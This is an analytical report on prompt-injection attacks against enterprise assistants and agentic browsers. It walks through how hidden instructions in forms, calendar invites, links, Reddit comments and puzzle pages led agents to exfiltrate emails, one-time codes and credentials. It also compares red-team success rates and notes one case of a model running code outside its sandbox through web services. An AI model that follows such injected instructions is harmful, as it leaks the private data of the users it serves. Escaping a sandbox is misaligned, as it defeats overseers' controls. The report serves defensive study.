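Salesforce's Agentforce provides agents that work with a company's customer records. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their public website, and each submission becomes a sales lead in those records. In July 2025, Noma Security reported that an attacker could put instructions for the agent in a submission, an attack it called ForcedLeak.

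As SecurityWeek explains, when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent followed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. The instructions mixed harmless questions, including one about combining colours, with a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. The agent looked up the email addresses and put them in an image URL. The attacker made the agent fetch the data, as in Rall and colleagues' experiment, whereas in EchoLeak the data was already in the context.

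Salesforce also had a list of approved sites for images, which still included my-salesforce-cms.com after that domain had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain for $5, according to BeyondMachines, and Willison reports that the data then appeared in their server's logs. An allowlist identifies a site by its domain name, which can change owners without anyone editing the list.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and introduced a rule that stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the rule to September 8, six weeks after Noma's report. The attack became public on September 25.

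These changes limit where data can go. Noma also blamed the model's failure to distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Restricting web addresses does not correct that failure, so a form submission could still make the agent give a misleading answer, such as describing a fake company as a promising customer.

### Calendar invitations and search links

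Noma also found a flaw it called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data, and in Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Google had already fixed it when Noma published its findings in December.

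An attacker could exploit GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, by putting instructions in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation. An employee's routine search was enough to trigger the instructions, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, and the attack could have stolen emails, calendars and documents. An outsider can write an invitation that then sits in the employee's own calendar. In SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, Noma calls the flaw an "architectural weakness", which suggests that it did not blame a single faulty filter.

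Attackers can also extract data through calendars. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) describes an attack in which an invitation led Gemini to create a new calendar event. The event's description contained private meeting details, and the attacker could read it. A ban on loading outside images would not have prevented this, since the data left through the calendar.

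In June 2026, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that did not require the attacker's text to be in the company's data. The Next Web reports that the attacker sent an employee a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, and that instructions in the link became part of a Copilot search when the employee clicked it. The attack then exploited other flaws, including one in when Copilot displayed its answer. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) says an attacker could steal data including emails, company files and one-time login codes. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Limiting who can write to a company's files would not have stopped SearchLeak, so even a staff-only assistant could have this weakness if it accepted requests through links.

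Microsoft scored SearchLeak's severity at 6.5 out of 10, partly because the employee had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. But the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the basis that the attack needed no user action. EchoLeak, which needed no click, had scored 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. These scores measure how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, but not how often attackers used it.

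### How browsers keep websites apart

A buyer may have the company's bank account open in one browser tab and an unfamiliar supplier's site in another. The supplier's page can run code in the browser, but the same-origin policy stops that code from reading the bank balance. Under this policy, content from one origin cannot read or change content from another unless the other site allows it. An origin is a site's protocol (such as HTTPS), domain name and port number.

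The policy also applies within a single page. Websites often use frames to embed content from elsewhere, such as an advertisement or a payment form. If the frame and the outer page have different origins, neither can read the other's content. The policy dates from 1995. The University of Washington credits browser security with making it safe to visit almost any website.

An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can read pages and, in some products, click and type. An agent that can read a bank's page and type into a supplier's page can carry data between them, as a person can by copying and pasting. The same-origin policy does not stop this because it restricts websites' code, not the user or an agent acting for the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the policy then protects users only as well as the agent resists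 prompt injection.

### The attack on Comet

Comet is an agentic browser from the AI company Perplexity. The browser company Brave examined it in July 2025 while developing an agent of its own. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe what happened when a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page on which someone had hidden instructions behind a comment's spoiler tag:

1. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
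2. It started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code to the user.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user had only clicked the summary button. The attacker needed only the ability to comment on a page the user might read, not a website or the user's email address. Khodayari and colleagues found few injections in comments, but this case shows that a single one can compromise an account.

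The data left Comet through an ordinary browser function, posting text on a website. Microsoft and Salesforce could restrict the web addresses in their assistants' answers without making the assistants much less useful, but if Perplexity prevented Comet from posting text, users would lose much of what they want from a browsing agent. Perplexity could instead ask users to confirm each post, as Chaikin and Sahib recommend for sensitive actions.

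Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then found that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported it again. Passing a single retest is therefore weak evidence that a browsing agent is safe.

### Tests of seven browsers

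Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built pages on separate domains and checked what each agent could read and do. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in both its ordinary mode and Agent Mode, which gives the agent more control.

| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Typed into a page on the page's instructions |
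|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read another site's frame and type into a page has the capabilities needed to bypass the same-origin policy. Four of the seven products could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one test, the outer page stole content from a frame, and in the other, a frame stole content from the outer page.

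The second direction is more worrying. Banks and other sensitive sites often prevent other websites from displaying their pages in a frame, or withhold the user's personal data from framed pages, but many pages with private content display advertisements. A hostile advertisement in a webmail page, for example, could get the agent to copy the user's emails into a form that automatically submits them to the attacker.

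Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no injection that worked on Gemini, Claude or Comet, though they had not set out to develop sophisticated ones. They told each agent to do what the page instructed, which made compliance more likely than in a normal attack. The four browsers that the University of Washington reports as creating ways around the policy include one where the attack was demonstrated and three where it would work if someone found a suitable injection.

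The safer products were also less capable. Firefox gave its agent only the outer page's text, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page. The agent received no information about whether the page had frames. Edge's agent could read tabs from different sites without asking permission, but it could not type into pages, so it had no obvious way to send the data to an attacker. Claude for Chrome could run its own code on any page. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could also read passwords that the browser displayed as dots.

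Atlas, Gemini and Comet mixed information from different sites in their chat history, even without an injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank site could exploit this by listing a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fraudulent at first but later give the user the number, having lost track of where it came from. They observed the mixing but did not test the scam. A purchasing assistant with the same weakness could confuse a real supplier's payment details with those from a fake site.

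Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven developers more than 60 days before publishing. They describe the replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. The University of Washington later listed Perplexity as having declined. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page lists Firefox inconsistently, both as having declined and as not having replied.

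OpenAI's response is hard to reconcile with the paper, which calls the Atlas attack a full proof of concept. They may disagree because OpenAI seems to want an injection that works under normal conditions, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner are concerned about a design in which the model's refusal is the only protection. A developer has good reason to fix such a design before anyone finds an injection that works.

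Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, and Microsoft's browser was among the more restricted ones. The test pages and prompts are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### Later attacks on browser agents

In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX announced an attack that worked on six agentic browsers and plugins, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent accepted the game's rules, the next step sent it to the user's work account on GitHub. The agent copied login credentials from a file there and sent them to the attacker. The file was a harmless one that LayerX had prepared for the test.

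LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game. None of the six agents identified the theft as a violation of its rules. The attack worked against Comet and the Claude extension, in which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not found a working injection of this kind a few months earlier.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic tried a fix that failed. The developers of the other three products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not respond. OpenAI may have acted this time because LayerX presented a complete attack.

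Some attacks on browsing agents do not involve web content. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let any other extension in the user's browser fake a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, which included reading the user's Gmail and calendar. A company that let its purchasing assistant visit only approved websites would still be exposed to this attack.

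### What case reports can show

A single working demonstration proves that an attack route was open in a particular version of a product, and it can also reveal which protections failed. In EchoLeak, for example, an injection detector, a link filter and a list of approved sites all failed in the same attack. All three were outside the model, so a laboratory test of the model alone would not have covered them.

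A demonstration does not show how often attackers use a route. Measuring that would require knowing how many hostile emails Copilot users received and how many worked, and nobody has published those figures. The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none, because EchoLeak's instructions told Copilot not to mention the attacker's email, so an employee would have noticed a broken image at most. Microsoft was better placed to detect attacks because the stolen data passed through its own Teams service.

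Databases of AI incidents can make a demonstration look like an attack. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states that the flaw "directly led to harm". The news reports describe only that researchers discovered the flaw and what an attacker could have done with it. Anyone who counts incidents in such a database therefore needs to check whether each one had a victim.

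The record also depends on which products researchers choose to attack. They tend to pick well-known products that they can obtain, since a flaw in Copilot attracts more attention than a flaw in one manufacturer's purchasing assistant. Outsiders usually cannot test an assistant that a company built for its own staff, so the lack of published attacks on such assistants is not good evidence that they are safe.

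Commercial interests also influence which results companies publish. Aim sells protection against attacks like EchoLeak, and Brave was building a competitor to Comet. Their findings still seem sound, because Microsoft and Perplexity responded with fixes, but Aim and Brave have less reason to publicise products that withstood their attacks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study is more useful for comparing products because they ran the same tests on all seven products and reported the failures as well as the successes.

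How developers respond to researchers affects what is published about their products. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft through agentic browsers but does not name the products, because their developers declined to coordinate on disclosure. A developer that cooperates may therefore have more flaws publicly attributed to its product than one that refuses, even if its product is safer.

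For these reasons, the number of cases in each group is not evidence of whether internal assistants or browsing agents are riskier. How the attacks worked is more informative. In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, outsiders could write directly to the data the assistant searched, so all three products were mixed-source assistants. Blocking their access to the web would not have stopped hostile text from reaching them.

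The browsing agents could generally reach more private data and had more ways to send it out. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak each relied on an oversight that the developer could correct in a list of approved sites. The attacks on Comet and Atlas relied on the agent's ability to read one site and write to another, which is much of the reason to have a browsing agent.

| Case | Who could write the text | How it reached the model | Private data in reach | How data could leave | What the fix changed |
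|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who could email an employee | Copilot's search retrieved the email | Anything in Copilot's context | In an image address, through an approved Teams service | Microsoft fixed its servers and removed certain links and images from outside content |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | Anyone who could fill in a public form | An employee asked about the lead | Customer records | In an image address, to a lapsed domain on the approved list | Salesforce regained the domain and blocked output to untrusted addresses |
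| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | Anyone who could send an email or invitation, or share a document | An employee ran a routine search | Emails, calendars and documents | Automatically, without a click | Google patched the products |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who could send an employee a link | The employee clicked, and the link's text entered a search | Emails, files and login codes | Through linked flaws, including one in how Copilot displayed answers | Microsoft patched the product |
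| Brave's attack (Perplexity Comet) | Anyone who could comment on Reddit | The user asked for a summary of the page | Accounts the user was logged in to | In a public reply to the comment | Perplexity's first fixes did not fully work |
| University of Washington attack (ChatGPT Atlas) | The owner of a page or of a frame within it | The user asked the agent about the page | Content from other sites on the same page | In a form that submitted itself | No fix reported; OpenAI declined the report |
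| BioShocking (six browser agents) | The owner of a web page | The agent played a puzzle on the page | Accounts the user was logged in to | The agent sent it as a step in the game | OpenAI fixed Atlas; LayerX says Anthropic's fix failed |

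## Red-team attack rates by type of content

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to test it. A red-team test includes failed attacks as well as successful ones, unlike a case report, so it can measure how often an attack works.

### Anthropic's results from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks submitted in its public competitions, choosing ones that worked against many models. A successful attack makes an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making a payment.

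| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases. For most other developers' models, the rate was 24% to 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, but it tested the public versions of other developers' models, which may include such safeguards.

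Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved GUI computer use, in which an agent looks at screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. The success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding, and 0.0% for tool use, in which tools return text to the agent.

This comparison rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, by Anthropic's counts. The coding result also partly reflects an older model, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests sent about half of the coding runs to Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate was about the same for both models.

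Other models show a similar weakness, which makes the pattern more credible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark came from GUI computer use. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, was less resistant there than the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says the model is similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

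### One attempt and many attempts

The success rate per attempt understates a persistent attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. The earlier exposure formula applies here too, with the success rate of one attempt in place of the share of hostile pages. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100.

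Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an earlier Gray Swan result for that model, with attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. It probably rose more slowly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case where attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

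The gap between settings can also grow with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Attacks on a GUI agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

An attacker can also try the same attack on many targets. Anthropic gives the example of sending one email to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate per inbox, the attacker would average one success, and would have a 63% chance of at least one if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because many of the agents would be running the same model, and the email would be likely to succeed or fail on many of them together.

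### Browser agents

Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, help show what has changed. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are shares of individual attacks.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
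| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards had little effect. The improved ones stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that had beaten the originals, whichever model was running, which is a larger effect than switching from the weakest model to the strongest. The 1.4% figure is the success rate per attempt, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so it may have succeeded at least once in a much larger share of environments.

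By July 2026, the attack success rate against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 had fallen to zero across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own testing, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The sample may not be fair, because a test built from known techniques could easily omit a trick like LayerX's puzzle, which had worked on Anthropic's browser extension.

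OpenAI has tried to find new techniques before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that it trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. To develop an attack, the model goes through a loop:

1. It writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
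2. The simulator runs the Atlas agent on the injection and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection.
4. It repeats these steps several times before settling on a final version.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including some methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

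OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent to resist the attacks it had found and released the new version to all users. It still says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams against people. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. The post gives no attack success rates, so a company can't use it to judge how much safer the new version is.

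OpenAI later published figures for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks written by another automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in content that the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI describes its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

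### Public competitions

Gray Swan's competitions provide a check on developers' own tests, though not a fully independent one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan designed with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. It had 464 participants and a prize fund of $40,000. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, as did staff of the British institute and its American counterpart.

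Participants attacked 13 models in three settings. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its reply. For example, one injection told an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

The contest produced 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By setting, they were:

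| Setting | Where the attacker's text appeared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Fields in tool results, such as messages and reviews | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Sidebars, advertisements and similar parts of a web interface | 3.13% |
| Coding | Comments, configuration files and descriptions of code changes | 2.51% |

The averages cover different sets of models, because three models could not process images and so were not tested in the computer-use scenarios. Some models also departed from the average order. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time in computer use and 0.6% in tool use, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% and 8.9% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues say that Opus 4.5 was the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, but by their own figures this was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

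Participants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest and showed no sign of running out of attacks. Some attacks worked widely. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. On the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had succeeded once succeeded again at least half the time. An attacker who has found a working text can therefore expect to succeed far more often than the average rate per attempt.

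Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the rates include every failed draft, as in the email contest, so they understate what a skilled attacker could achieve with a finished attack.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. When the researchers reran a selected set of these attacks, the success rate for most models approached 100% within ten attempts. In the contest, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones.

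### Why the reports cannot be ranked

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in several of these tests, and its results range from 0.5% to 63%.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | All attempts, including failed drafts | 0.5% |
| Browser extension, improved safeguards | Attacks by an automated attacker | 1.4% |
| Rerun of the competition's successful attacks | Attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
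| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Strong attacks chosen in advance | 4.7% |
| Browser extension, no safeguards | Attacks by an automated attacker | 8.0% |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which any attack succeeded | 35.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |

All of these figures could be accurate. A developer that published only the first would appear to have a far safer model than one that published only the last, even if both sold the same model.

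Attack rates from the same benchmark may not be comparable if its attacks have changed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. The figure for the same model was 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. On the same expanded set, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, which makes it nearly five times as resistant as Opus 5. Comparing that rate with the July figure would make it seem only twice as resistant.

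Different tests can also rank the same models differently. In the results that Schneier quotes, Sol was more robust than the other versions of GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, they succeeded most often against Sol, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In a comparison from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four settings and for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported one score, for connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. To compare models for a purchasing assistant, a buyer would need to run the same attacks on each one, with the safeguards and tools the assistant would have.

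### Whether web pages are harder to resist

None of these tests isolates web pages as a source. They group scenarios by how the agent works, and the groups also differ in content, tasks and the actions an attacker can trigger. Public web content can fall under tool use, as when the agent receives a review as text, or under computer use, as when it sees an advertisement on a booking page in a screenshot. In OpenAI's demonstration, the hostile text reached a browser agent by email.

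The high attack rates for GUI agents are therefore better evidence of the risk of using screenshots than of the risk of reading the web. Screenshots may make agents more vulnerable because they show an advertiser's text and the site's own buttons in the same image, with less to indicate who wrote what. If so, a purchasing assistant that operates an internal ordering system through screenshots could have the same weakness whenever a supplier's text appears on the screen.

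A fair test would put the same injection in an email, a shared document and a web page, and give the agent the same task and tools each time. *ClawSafety* came closer to this than the large competitions did, and in its tests attacks through web pages succeeded least often. The available evidence gives no good reason to think that web text is harder for a model to resist than an email with the same wording.

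Web access increases the number of people who can attempt an attack. Suppose each hostile text has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the purchasing assistant, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% if 20 dishonest suppliers each send one email, and 63% if the assistant reads 1,000 hostile web pages. But by the earlier exposure estimate, the assistant would have to read well over 100 million randomly chosen pages to encounter 1,000 hostile ones, while all 20 emails would arrive in its mailbox.

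## What access to the open web adds to an agent's abilities

Web access exposes an agent to more potential attackers, but it also lets the agent answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Researchers can measure this benefit by giving one model the same questions with and without search. Most published tests don't isolate the effect of search, because something else also changes between the two conditions.

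### One model, with and without search

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and services, runs one of the cleaner comparisons. Its Search Index pairs a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with search products from different companies and scores it on three sets of questions:

- DeepSearchQA has 900 broad research questions, many with a list as the answer. A typical one asks for every spell in a video game that meets certain conditions. The F1 score penalises both missing and incorrect items.
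- BrowseComp has questions about obscure facts that take several linked searches to find. For example, the model might have to name a structure in eastern Australia from seven clues, one of which is that it hosts a yearly dinner. The index uses 200 of the harder questions.
- AA-Omniscience has 600 factual questions in six fields, such as where the band in a particular short story came from.

The scores below date from November 27, 2026.

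| Question set | Without search | With the top-ranked search product | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| BrowseComp | 17 | 94 | 77 |
| AA-Omniscience | 38 | 74 | 36 |
| Average | 33 | 86 | 53 |

Even the lowest-ranked product on the leaderboard raised the average to 68. Searching with the top product increased the cost per question from about 0.3 cents to 3.7 cents but cut the estimated time from 25 seconds to 16.

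The model couldn't run code in either condition, so code can't explain the gain. However, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the model had to answer in a single call without search, while most search runs allowed up to 25 turns. Without search, the model already thought at length but lacked the facts, so extra time to think probably explains little of the BrowseComp result. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, the model wrote about 4,100 tokens per BrowseComp question without search and 1,600 to 2,900 with it.

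A better model would know more facts, but not enough to make search unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's new model had the highest score on the AA-Omniscience Index, 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The index covers recall and hallucination.

Other BrowseComp results don't include a score for the same model offline, so they show how well models search but not how much search improves their scores. In a June 2026 table from R&D World (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3%, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, or 93.3% when several agents worked together.

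An agent with web access can also find a benchmark's answers online. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detector found 11 more unintended solutions in a multi-agent test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Questions that search cannot easily answer

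Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that are difficult even for specialists. The questions are also intended to be unanswerable with a quick internet search, so web access should help less.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
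| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card and the next two from R&D World. The last row comes from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which copied it from DeepSeek's own results.

These gains can't be attributed to web access alone, because Fable 5.1's tools included code execution as well as search, and running a calculation could help with a physics question as much as reading a page would. DeepSeek did not specify its tools. Anthropic restricted its page-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In earlier tests, a model with an unrestricted tool could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox.

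The models that scored higher without tools generally gained less from them, which suggests that the web may help less with hard academic questions as models improve. Its benefit wouldn't shrink in the same way for a purchasing assistant, because a model can't learn next month's glove prices in training.

### Facts that change

The benefit of searching for recent information, where search should help most, depends heavily on the search engine. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about fast-changing subjects. The model answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With two other search tools, its accuracy fell below the no-search level, to 36.1% with DuckDuckGo and 41.0% with Tavily.

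That result also makes it harder to compare models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) cautions that a model's apparent skill at searching may partly reflect which pages its search engine covers.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points. But search can also mislead models with out-of-date results. When open-weight models answered sports questions from search snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were out of date, compared with one in 48 (about 2%) when they cited a page they had opened. The models chose which pages to open, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

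A purchasing assistant that relied on search snippets could quote an old price. Opening the supplier's page would help, but it would also put much more of the supplier's text into the assistant's context.

### Research that combines company files and the web

Few of these questions resemble office work, where an agent might need both a confidential budget and a public price list to answer one question. *DRBench* (2025) comes closer, with 100 research tasks, each with a fictional user and company, that require the agent to combine private documents with public web pages. Because the tasks were designed to need both, the benchmark does not measure how often a company's ordinary questions need the web.

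*Don't Stop Early* (2026) tests an agent that does research for sales staff in two configurations. In one, the agent can search only the public web. In the other, it can also search company documents, customer records and past conversations. Comparing the two can show what internal data adds to a web agent. A company considering web access for an internal agent would also need results from a third configuration, with internal data only, to see what the web adds.

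A manufacturer could test what web search adds by giving its purchasing assistant 50 requests from past purchases, once with web search and once without. Its buyers would then judge whether the recommendations differed and which were better. The result would be more useful to the company than a public benchmark score, provided that the assistant could not find out through web search what the company had actually bought.

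### How much searching is enough

More searching usually helps at first. *DeepDive* (2025) raised a search agent's limit on tool calls and found that its BrowseComp accuracy improved steadily when plotted on a logarithmic scale, which implies that each further gain takes more calls than the last. For example, if going from 8 calls to 16 added three points, the next three might take an increase from 16 to 32.

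*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across five models and four types of task, accuracy generally rose with longer runs, then levelled off or fell. On individual questions, agents switched between right and wrong answers as the runs got longer. These results may differ from DeepDive's partly because DeepDive's agent could decide when to stop, while these agents had to use up their whole budget.

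Extra searches are an imperfect defence. In the SAFESEARCH experiment, they reduced successful attacks only when Dong and colleagues forced the agent to make them, and forcing an agent to keep searching may make its ordinary answers worse.

The number of searches is also a poor measure of research quality. In the August results from Artificial Analysis, the model averaged 13.6 searches per question and scored 67 with one company's fastest product, but averaged 9.0 searches and scored 73 with the same company's basic product. Poor search results probably led the model to search again. On *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where every model used the same search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest while making fewer searches than other top models. DeepDive's agent was more accurate on attempts that took fewer calls, probably because it stopped early when it had found a good answer.

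*Look It Up* (2025) recommends limiting an assistant to one search for stable, well-defined facts. For fast-changing information, it found that repeated searches brought diminishing returns, and it suggests giving the model live data through a separate tool. A low search limit would also reduce the assistant's exposure to hostile pages.

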